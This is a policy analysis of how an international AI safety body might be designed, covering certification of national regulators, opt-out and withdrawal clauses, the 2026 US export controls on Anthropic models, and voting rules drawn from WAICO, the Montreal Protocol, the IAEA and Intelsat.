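The most developed plan for leaving developers to their own governments comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws. It would not certify companies or models. The scheme has five steps:

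1. The organisation writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each government puts the standards into national law and licenses its own developers.
3. The organisation audits the government, checking whether its law meets the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. A government that passes receives certification. One that fails can ask for help with whatever the auditors found.
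5. Certified governments ban imports of products that contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction anywhere in their supply chain. They can also refuse to sell that jurisdiction advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues sketch three licences for the national laws. A developer would need one to train any of the largest models, and another for each model that uses more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and would lose it if they rented computing power to an unlicensed developer. This would help the regulator spot secret training runs. Trager and colleagues expect the computation figure to need adjusting, and it was low from the start. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twenty times that amount.

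The organisation would help make the rules and would inspect the regulators. Governments would keep the power to issue licences, inspect companies and impose penalties. A small country without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf, but its own authorities would still impose any penalty.

The main reason to leave inspections to national governments is the risk that international inspectors would spy. Scholars believe that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. If American officials inspect American developers and Chinese officials inspect Chinese ones, neither country has to show its methods to the other.

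Trade bans enforce the certification scheme. In a stronger version of the plan, a government must write the bans into its own law before it can be certified. The bans would then start without a new vote once a country lost its certificate, and members would have to organise to avoid them. Under most agreements, members have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather others bore the cost. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that agreements with enforcement provisions tied to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

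### How the aviation audits work

Aviation already leaves enforcement to national governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and publishes the state's level of compliance, but it can't ground an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries meet ICAO's standards and can keep their airlines out of the United States if they don't. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

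The penalty can be less than a complete ban. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Countries can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO's staff in training Kyrgyz officials on site, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

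Governments can still be stricter than ICAO without asking it first. In 2015 an airliner crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, and Britain stopped all flights to and from the airport on its own authority.

Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. An aircraft has to land somewhere, and officials there can turn it away, whereas people can download an AI model from another country or use one that runs in a data centre abroad. The great powers also want much the same thing from aviation safety. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that these powers' interests in AI differ more, and that some governments might use inspections to learn what a rival's companies can do.

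### Who would bar trade with the United States or China?

The threat of losing trade works when certified countries buy enough of a country's exports. Suppose a country exports AI products worth *X* a year, certified countries buy a share *s* of them, and meeting the standards would cost *C*. Ignoring any safety benefit to the country itself, joining is worthwhile when *sX* is greater than *C*. With exports of 100 and a cost of 30, certified countries must buy more than 30% of the exports. If they buy 50%, the country joins. But if one large market that buys 30% then leaves the scheme, the remaining 20% is worth less than the cost, so the country does better to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets might start this kind of cascade.

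The calculation also leaves out the harm a ban would do to the countries that impose it. If the United States lost its certificate, European and Japanese governments would have to cut off their own hospitals, banks and software companies from most of the best models. The effect would be like the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, but with many more products and no end date. Governments that fear losing American models won't readily ban them. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) announced a white paper that treats Washington's ability to withdraw models as a threat to British critical infrastructure.

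Chips give other governments a little more leverage over the United States. American companies design most advanced AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold supplies from the United States if it were uncertified. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it is hard to imagine its government doing so over a safety certificate.

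A chip ban would hurt China more, but the United States already restricts the advanced chips that China can buy. Under the proposal, certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. China could therefore admit the auditors, pass the audit and still not get the chips, which gives it little reason to apply. Import bans would also be hard to enforce against Chinese open-weight models. A factory in Germany can download one and run it on its own computers, and a customs officer could not tell from the finished product that the factory had used it.

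A narrower penalty would be more credible. Members could follow the FAA's treatment of Mexico by continuing to buy the models they already use but refusing new ones from an uncertified country. Even that would be painful when new models appear every few weeks, and a government that expected the others to give in would have reason to wait.

The proposal has gaps besides enforcement. It covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous project into its military or intelligence services. A certificate describes a regulator rather than an individual model, so it is a poor tool for deciding whether a particular model must be stopped immediately. If a frontier country won't reveal the research behind a standard it recommends, the other members must accept the standard on trust or reject it.

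Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of friendly countries might start first and admit others later. It could agree faster and share more secrets, but it would have few frontier developers to regulate without the United States. If China were left out, American developers would still have their main reason to keep racing.

### Refusing a rule

A charter can allow members to opt out of a rule without leaving the body. The World Health Organization (WHO) has long allowed this under its International Health Regulations, which oblige governments to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. When the World Health Assembly, the WHO's plenary, amends the regulations, the change binds every member that doesn't reject it by a deadline.

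Under the 2005 text of the International Health Regulations, members had 18 months to reject an amendment, and amendments took effect after 24 months. In 2022 the World Health Assembly shortened these periods to 10 and 12 months for later amendments. It adopted the next set on 1 June 2024, creating a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The period for rejecting them began when the WHO notified members on 19 September 2024, so most members had until 19 July 2025.

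The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, one day before the deadline. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and secretary of state, Marco Rubio, objected that the amendments would expand the WHO's role in American health policy. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments respected national sovereignty and that his organisation could not order lockdowns. The United States had already given notice that it was leaving the WHO, but its officials said the amendments would still have bound it if it had not rejected them. The amendments took effect for most other countries on 19 September 2025.

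The method is faster than an ordinary treaty amendment, which can wait years for parliaments to ratify it. A government with no strong view doesn't delay the others. But ten months is far too long for AI. At the pace Micah Carroll expects, about twenty significant new models would appear before the deadline. Members might get a few weeks to refuse a new capability threshold, and those that needed longer could accept it provisionally.

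A larger problem is that the effect of an opt-out depends on which country refuses. If a country with no frontier developer opts out of a threshold, the other members lose very little. If the United States opts out, the threshold no longer applies to most of the companies it was written for. The charter could at least require a refusing government to publish its reasons and describe the safeguards it will use instead. It should also prevent a government from accepting a threshold for companies while quietly exempting its own military projects. One precedent is the health regulations, which members may accept with reservations. If a third of the other states object to a reservation, the Assembly can eventually vote on whether it is compatible with the regulations' purpose.

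### Leaving

The best-known exit clause in arms control is Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It allows a member to withdraw if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what those events are.

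North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two sites where the agency suspected hidden nuclear waste. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was ending the suspension. North Korea claimed that only one day of the notice period remained and declared itself free of the treaty from the next day.

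The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal to give other governments time to respond, but in 2003 North Korea gave them one day. The other members have never agreed on whether this withdrawal was valid. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

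An AI charter could easily close that loophole by making a suspended notice lapse, so that a government that changed its mind again would have to start over. The length of the notice is harder to choose. A developer could finish a training run in three months, which makes it more important that stop orders issued before the notice remain in force until their conditions are met. Members could also agree in advance on measures that begin on the day a government gives notice, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips, so that they don't spend the notice period arguing. A determined government could still leave, but leaving would be slower and more expensive, and the other members would have a chance to prepare.

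### How Washington used its powers in 2026

On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter containing an order that led the company to switch off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. This was the first known time the US had used export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

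The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one, which exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, as long as they do it through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

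Britain had no say in the decision, even though its AI Security Institute had tested both models before release, as a minister told the House of Lords in a debate (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another speaker complained that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. On 26 June the US government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on both models.

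Anthropic won permission to resume through private negotiations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to deal with security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland reported. Neither side explained what technical changes had secured the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and it hoped the arrangement might become "the beginning of a template for effective global coordination" (Fortune, 2026). Other countries couldn't learn much from the arrangement because they hadn't seen its terms.

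In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and a senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. An executive order in June had already set out a voluntary arrangement for the US government to preview models before any other partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from the British defence think tank RUSI.

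It isn't clear how much testing the request prevented. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute when it launched the model on 1 September, about three weeks before the request became public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. But his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

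Washington reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by the Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). His caution was sensible, because *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Another request from Washington could therefore end its access again.

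A government should probably keep the power to halt a model faster than the body would, as Britain did with flights to Sharm el-Sheikh. A halt may cut off other members' access to a product, but it does not expose them to a new danger. If a government blocks other members' inspectors, however, they cannot check whether its assurances are true. The charter could therefore let members set stricter rules than the common ones but forbid them to withhold evidence from the body's evaluators. It could still give the home government a head start of perhaps a few days to protect its own systems.

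### Can governments keep these powers and still be bound?

Those who want governments to retain authority over AI can cite a 1946 American proposal that would have left governments very little authority over nuclear energy. An international body would have owned or managed dangerous nuclear activities and licensed and inspected the rest. The Soviet Union refused, and the body was never created. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened eleven years later with far weaker powers and still operates. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also objected to letting the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were in place. But neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept a body with such powers over AI today.

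Bodies that leave more to governments have attracted almost every country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, so the right to leave doesn't by itself cause members to leave. But most members never wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to withdraw, and the treaty did least to restrain the country that did. Wide membership is therefore weak evidence that governments will keep a promise when it conflicts with their interests.

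The body would have the most trouble enforcing an order that told the United States or China to halt its leading AI developer. Under jurisdictional certification, the host government would still decide whether to enforce the order, and its trading partners would have to harm their own economies to punish a refusal. Critics of letting governments keep this authority are largely right about stop orders, which could end up with no force at all. Their case is weaker for warnings and inspections. A government can promise to pass on incident reports and admit outside evaluators without giving up its power to license or punish anyone, and the other members will find out fairly quickly if it breaks that promise.

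## Voting rules: consensus, majorities and weighted votes

Losing a vote matters little to a government that can refuse any rule, but once a charter makes decisions binding, the voting rule determines how often a government must carry out a decision it opposed. Treaties typically give each member state one vote (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024, *Voting rights in treaties*). Charters differ more in how many votes a decision needs, and a few give some members more votes than others.

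| Rule | A decision passes if | What it takes to block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every member votes for it | One member votes no, abstains or stays away | World Bank, on members' right to withdraw |
| Consensus | no member present formally objects | One member present objects | NATO |
| Simple majority | more than half of the votes cast support it | Half of the votes cast | Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, on most questions |
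| Qualified majority | a set share above one half supports it, such as two thirds | Just over one third of the votes cast | World Health Organization, on its budget |
| Double majority | it wins in two separately counted groups of members | Half of either group | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| Weighted voting | its supporters hold enough votes, and members hold different numbers | One large member may be enough | International Monetary Fund |

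The difference between consensus and unanimity matters in practice, though people often use the words interchangeably. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by keeping quiet, which is easier to defend at home than voting for it.

### The trade-off

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argued that every voting rule imposes two costs on a member. The first, which they called external costs, is the harm from decisions that pass against the member's wishes. It falls as the number of votes required rises, and disappears under unanimity. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with the number of votes required, most steeply near unanimity, because each member knows the others need its vote and can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimizes the sum of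 the two costs.

On this view, a majority of one half plus one has no special status. The best rule also varies with the type of decision. A low threshold is enough for deciding the format of incident reports, because losing that vote does a member little harm, whereas losing a vote on a stop order could do it enormous harm.

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes later applied the same reasoning to international organisations. They predict that groups of similar states will choose looser voting rules, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought describes the overview as a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, but the prediction makes sense because a government worries less about being outvoted by countries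 that want roughly what it wants.

### What the rules do to the odds

If each member has a 90% chance of supporting a given proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them support it is 59% with five members and about 5% with 29, the number of countries that first signed the agreement for China's new AI organisation. A two-thirds rule needs four votes out of five, or 20 out of 29.

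| | 5 members | 29 members |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, each member 90% likely to agree | 59% | 5% |
| Two thirds, each member 90% likely to agree | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Unanimity, each member 60% likely to agree | 8% | Almost never |
| Two thirds, each member 60% likely to agree | 34% | 21% |

Adding members makes unanimity much harder to reach. It makes a two-thirds majority easier to reach if average support is above two thirds, and harder if it is below. Under unanimity, a body of 29 would pass half of its proposals only if each member independently supported about 97.6% of them. Consensus, which requires only that no member formally objects, is somewhat easier to reach. If each member dislikes 10% of proposals but formally objects to only half of those, a proposal's chance of passing rises from 5% under unanimity to 23% under consensus.

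A government can use the same numbers to decide which rule to prefer. Suppose it gains 1 when a measure it supports passes and loses *L* when one it opposes passes. Under unanimity with 29 members, it never loses, but only about 5% of proposals pass, so the average proposal is worth about 0.05 to it. Under a two-thirds rule, nearly everything passes, and the average proposal is worth about 0.9 − 0.1*L*. The government does better under the two-thirds rule as long as *L* is below about 8.5.

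A country without a frontier developer would probably be well below that figure on most questions. The United States could be far above it on a stop order against OpenAI, and China could be far above it on one against DeepSeek. These governments would therefore disagree about the voting rule before anyone proposed an order.

Many governments follow an ally rather than decide independently, so these percentages are not forecasts. If all 29 members took their lead from three countries, each 90% likely to agree, unanimity would succeed 73% of the time instead of 5%. Alliances can also make a two-thirds majority harder to reach. If ten members always voted together and opposed one proposal in ten, those proposals would fail because the other 19 members couldn't supply the required 20 votes. The success rate therefore couldn't exceed 90%, compared with more than 99.9% if all 29 voted independently.

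Governments also bargain before they vote. The sponsors of a proposal soften it to win support, or drop it if they expect to lose. A body that adopts everything put to the vote may still be deadlocked, because important proposals never reach a vote. Under unanimity, a government may object to a proposal it likes to win a concession on something else.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the main example of a new AI organisation with a written voting rule. In June 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) gave its plans one point out of five for formal structure because it lacked basics such as a budget and decision rules. The founding agreement filled many of these gaps a month later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*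 (2026) reported that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July.

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes WAICO's rules. WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes the decisions and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chairperson at its annual plenary session. A plenary needs two thirds of all member states for a quorum, and it decides by consensus. If members can't reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting.

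Fourteen of the 29 member countries, or 48%, could decide for all of them. The quorum is two thirds of the membership, which rounds up to 20. If only 20 members attend and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority takes 14 votes. Magliveras gives the number as 13, but 13 out of 20 is just short of two thirds.

The number could fall further if members abstain. The UN General Assembly doesn't count members that abstain as voting. If WAICO adopts the same practice and five of the 20 members present abstain, ten votes will pass a decision.

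A minority can also protect itself fairly easily. If all 29 members attend, ten can defeat a proposal by voting against it. If those ten stay away, the remaining 19 are too few for a quorum. Fourteen countries can therefore win only when the other members are absent or divided, and a government that cares about the outcome will attend.

China proposed the organisation and will host it, but under these rules it would have no more votes than Laos. Members will pay different amounts, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, but by Magliveras's calculation each would have one vote. This is a real concession by China, but it gives up little so far because WAICO's listed functions are limited. They include coordinating AI strategies and technical standards, building policy consensus and helping members acquire AI skills. They cover only civilian AI and do not include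 inspecting a developer or stopping one.

Magliveras thinks that WAICO could eventually issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. China would then have more reason to worry about a coalition of 14. But any state can apply to join, and Guey and colleagues note that China's design for WAICO has no test of shared values. Such varied members will find consensus difficult, and by Posner and Sykes's reasoning they should also be wary of majority votes. Magliveras expects the European Union and others with their own rules to stay out. If the United States also stays out, WAICO votes may apply to Chinese developers but won't apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

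It is less clear whether the organisation legally exists yet. More countries signed after the first ceremony, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam at a second ceremony on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, according to the ministry's spokesman in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). If all 38 join, the quorum will be 26 and the smallest group that can win a vote will be 18.

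Signing doesn't bring the agreement into force, however. It needs three ratifications, and only two governments are known to have approved it:

- China's legislature decided to ratify on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so.
- Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November. It instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications.

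Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the agreement's entry into force and the Russian decree. The date probably applies only to the decree. If China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, two more countries would have had to ratify within three weeks, and the agreement would have had to take effect almost immediately afterwards. A third country may have ratified quietly. Iran took part in what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, but signatories often meet to prepare a new body before its treaty is in force. Until China announces a third ratification, a drafter should treat WAICO as signed but not confirmed to be in force.

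If WAICO starts with only three members, two will form a quorum and two votes will carry a decision, or one vote if only two members attend and the other abstains. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement. A charter for an AI safety body could avoid this by requiring more ratifications before it takes effect and by naming countries that must be among those ratifying it.

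### Binding the outvoted: the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It lets members tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list through an "adjustment", which binds every party, including any that voted against it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
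2. The parties make every effort to agree by consensus.
3. If that fails, they vote. The adjustment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, and also a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries taking part in the vote.
4. The adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice, without any parliament having to ratify it.

An amendment adopted in 1990 added the two extra majorities. The original text required the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to represent at least half of the group's total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users most of the power. About 150 of today's 198 parties count as developing countries, so under a plain two-thirds rule they could outvote all the industrialised countries. The separate majorities prevent this, but they also allow about 25 industrialised countries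 to block an adjustment that everyone else supports.

The parties have adjusted the limits repeatedly. In 2007, for instance, they agreed to end production of a class of refrigerants ten years earlier than planned. They made all these decisions by consensus and have never used the vote.

A country that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle for a compromise, so the rule may have helped without anyone using it. It also helped that chemical companies developed substitutes, that a fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and that the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A reluctant AI developer would have no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model. Nearly every government in the world has accepted the protocol's rule that others can outvote it, but none has yet lost a vote, so we don't know whether governments would obey if they did.

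An AI body could use the same method for capability thresholds. Governments would ratify a list of dangerous capabilities once, and members could then adjust the level at which each one triggers safeguards. Adding a capability to the list would need a new ratification, as adding a chemical does under the protocol. The six-month waiting periods would have to shrink to weeks because new models appear so often.

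The two groups could be countries that host a frontier developer and countries that do not. Much would depend on the definition of a host. If only the United States and China qualify, a majority of the hosts requires both, so each has a veto. If five countries qualify, the other three can outvote them. Governments would fight harder over this definition than over the size of the majority, so the charter should define a host in measurable terms, such as the computing power used to train models in the country.

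### A majority against a member: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can formally find that a country has broken its nuclear safeguards obligations. The Board has 35 member states, each with one vote. The outgoing Board picks some of them for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the rest. Budget decisions and the choice of a director general need a two-thirds majority, but most other decisions, including findings against a country, need only a simple majority of those present and voting. The quorum is two thirds of the Board, or 24 members, so 13 votes could be enough for such a finding.

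The Board usually works by consensus, but it has voted on its hardest cases. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with five abstentions, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach again, by 19 votes to 3. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two didn't vote. The same votes would have produced different results under other rules.

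| Rule | Votes needed | Result on 12 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting (the actual rule) | 12 of 22 | Passes |
| Two thirds of those voting | 15 of 22 | Passes |
| Majority of all Board members | 18 of 35 | Passes |
| Two thirds of all Board members | 24 of 35 | Fails |
| Consensus | No objection | Fails |
| Unanimity | 35 of 35 | Fails |

Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal here passes or fails depending on whether the rule counts only the members that vote or all members of the Board. Which members are counted can matter as much as the fraction, though drafters tend to argue about the fraction. Many governments will abstain on a politically dangerous question, and if the rule counts all members, each abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

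Iran responded to the finding by announcing a new uranium enrichment site. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July, and the agency's inspectors left two days later. In late August, Britain, France and Germany started the process that restored UN sanctions a month later. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, so the vote doesn't explain the war, and the bombing probably did more than the vote to end the inspections.

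The case shows that a majority can reach a finding over the objections of two great powers, which consensus would not have allowed. But the finding fixed nothing by itself, and the country concerned was able to shut the inspectors out just when other governments most needed to know what it was doing. An AI developer's home government could do the same to outside evaluators after losing a vote on a stop order. The AI body's charter should therefore keep inspection rights separate from any finding and set an agreed penalty for expelling inspectors.

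The Board's method of choosing members may be easier to copy than its voting rule. The Board reserves seats for the most advanced countries, which keeps the governments with the most expertise involved without giving them extra votes. An AI board could do the same for the main host countries.

### Votes by investment: Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone but, according to Forethought, gave up some control to get the public-relations benefits of an international organisation.

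Members' votes depended on how much they invested. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with about 61% of the votes, enough to win any simple majority. Important decisions therefore needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, so at least some European countries had to agree. If a decision was still stuck after 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could find without European support.

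The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, tied each member's investment to its use of the system and reduced American control. No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. An important decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors supported it, and together they held two thirds of the votes; or
- all but three of the governors supported it, however few votes they held.

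A member with 40% could stop the first route alone, because the others had only 60%. It needed three allies to stop the second.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered most of the world by 1969. More than 100 countries eventually joined, and it remained an intergovernmental organisation until it was privatised in 2001. The Soviet Union set up a competing network instead of joining, and became a member only in 1991. Weighted votes therefore worked well among countries that were mostly friendly to the United States, but they did not bring in its main rival.

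The case for copying Intelsat is that the United States is ahead in AI, as it was in satellites, and could again go on alone. It is more likely to join a body in which its votes reflect its lead, and allies may accept a smaller share in return for access and some influence. Forethought tentatively thinks weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, and points out that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where they hold about 3% and 1% of the votes. It adds that governments may accept such small shares only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute a lot of money.

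ITER, a fusion research project, shows that rivals can accept weighted votes too. Its members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. The EU has 45% of the votes, and no other member has much more than 10%. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, new members and many other decisions, so the weights matter less than they seem to.

Intelsat and ITER were set up to build something, and members that invested more stood to lose more if the project failed. That is a good reason to give larger investors more votes in a joint AI laboratory, but a weak argument for doing so in a body that regulates AI. The countries with the most computing power also have the most to lose from a stop order, while an accident would harm people in every country, including those with no data centres.

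Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 11 members hold votes according to their computing power: 70% for the United States, 15% for China and 15% shared equally among nine others. The United States has more than two thirds of the votes and can pass any decision alone. Intelsat's cap would cut its share to 40% and divide the other 30 points equally among the other members, leaving China with 18% and the nine others with about 4.7% each. The United States and China would then need two smaller members to reach two thirds. But Intelsat's second route would also let any eight governors pass a decision, so eight of the nine smaller members could overrule both countries. Neither would be likely to accept that for stop orders, but without the second route the United States could block any decision alone.

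### What comparative studies have found

*Decision-making in International Organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren, 2022) is the broadest test of whether voting rules affect what an organisation gets done. It measures how fast the yearly output of decisions grew or shrank in each of 30 international organisations from 1980 to 2011, and compares this with three features of the organisation's design: how far members had given up their veto by accepting majority votes, how much authority they had handed to independent bodies such as a secretariat, and how much access they gave to outside groups such as companies and charities.

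Majority voting was associated with faster growth in output. Access for outside groups also helped more in organisations that relied more on majority votes, and independent bodies helped more where outside groups had better access. This is some evidence that a looser voting rule will do more good in an AI body that also has a capable secretariat and well-informed outsiders.

Heiner Schulz and Thomas König (2000) studied how long the European Union took to decide on proposals made between 1984 and 1995. Governments reached decisions faster when they could use a qualified majority than when they needed unanimity, while a larger role for the European Parliament slowed decisions down. Most of the proposals were for ordinary laws that took many months, so the result is weak evidence about decisions due within hours.

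In a survey that Forethought summarises, staff of international organisations thought that organisations with consensus rules were worse at solving problems. They thought better of organisations with independent secretariats and of those with members from a single region. The survey measured opinions, and staff in a slow organisation may blame its voting rule for disagreements that any rule would have exposed.

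Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton studied which voting rules governments choose. In their data on 266 organisations founded after 1944, roughly 45% used majority votes, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, according to Forethought. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. Whether the founders were democracies made no significant difference. An AI body that could halt a country's leading developer would look like a security organisation to many governments, so they would probably ask for unanimity.

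Governments choose their own voting rules, which also makes the other findings harder to interpret. If they accept majority votes mainly when they already agree, their organisations will make more decisions because of that agreement, but the voting rule will appear to be the cause. Sommerer and colleagues followed each organisation over time, which helps, but they couldn't assign voting rules at random.

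The measure of output is also a problem for anyone designing a safety body, because it treats routine and historic resolutions alike and doesn't measure whether governments complied. An AI body that issued 50 stop orders a year might be worse than one that issued two good ones. None of these studies tests the most important case here, an urgent order against a powerful member that objects. The IAEA's votes on Iran come closer, though Iran is much weaker than the United States or China.

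### A rule for each decision

Capability thresholds are the best candidates for a binding majority vote because they apply to every developer and members have time to negotiate them. In the nineteenth century, international technical unions were among the first organisations to give up unanimity. Forethought attributes this partly to their narrow tasks and partly to the experts who ran them, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. A double majority on the Montreal model would give host countries some protection without giving every member a veto.

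Incident warnings shouldn't need a vote. A false alarm creates some extra work for members, but a single objection or a missing quorum could delay a real warning until it was useless. The charter could let the secretariat send a warning to the small group that needs it, and have members review the decision later.

A stop order needs a voting rule that a few absent or frightened governments can't distort. A majority of all the members of a small board would be reasonable. On a board of 35, an order would need 18 votes, so 13 members could not halt a developer while many of the others were away, and a moderate number of abstentions would not block the order. Host governments will probably demand more protection than this, and may refuse to join without it.

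The charter must specify what happens if members can't agree on whether a developer may resume work. Suppose that 15 of 29 members want a halt to continue and 14 want to lift it. Neither side has the 20 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, so the halt continues if lifting it requires that majority and ends if extending it does.

Independent reviewers could report whether a developer has met the conditions for lifting a halt, and overruling them should take a two-thirds vote. Members would need two thirds to continue the halt if the reviewers report that the developer has met the conditions, and two thirds to lift it if they report that it has not.

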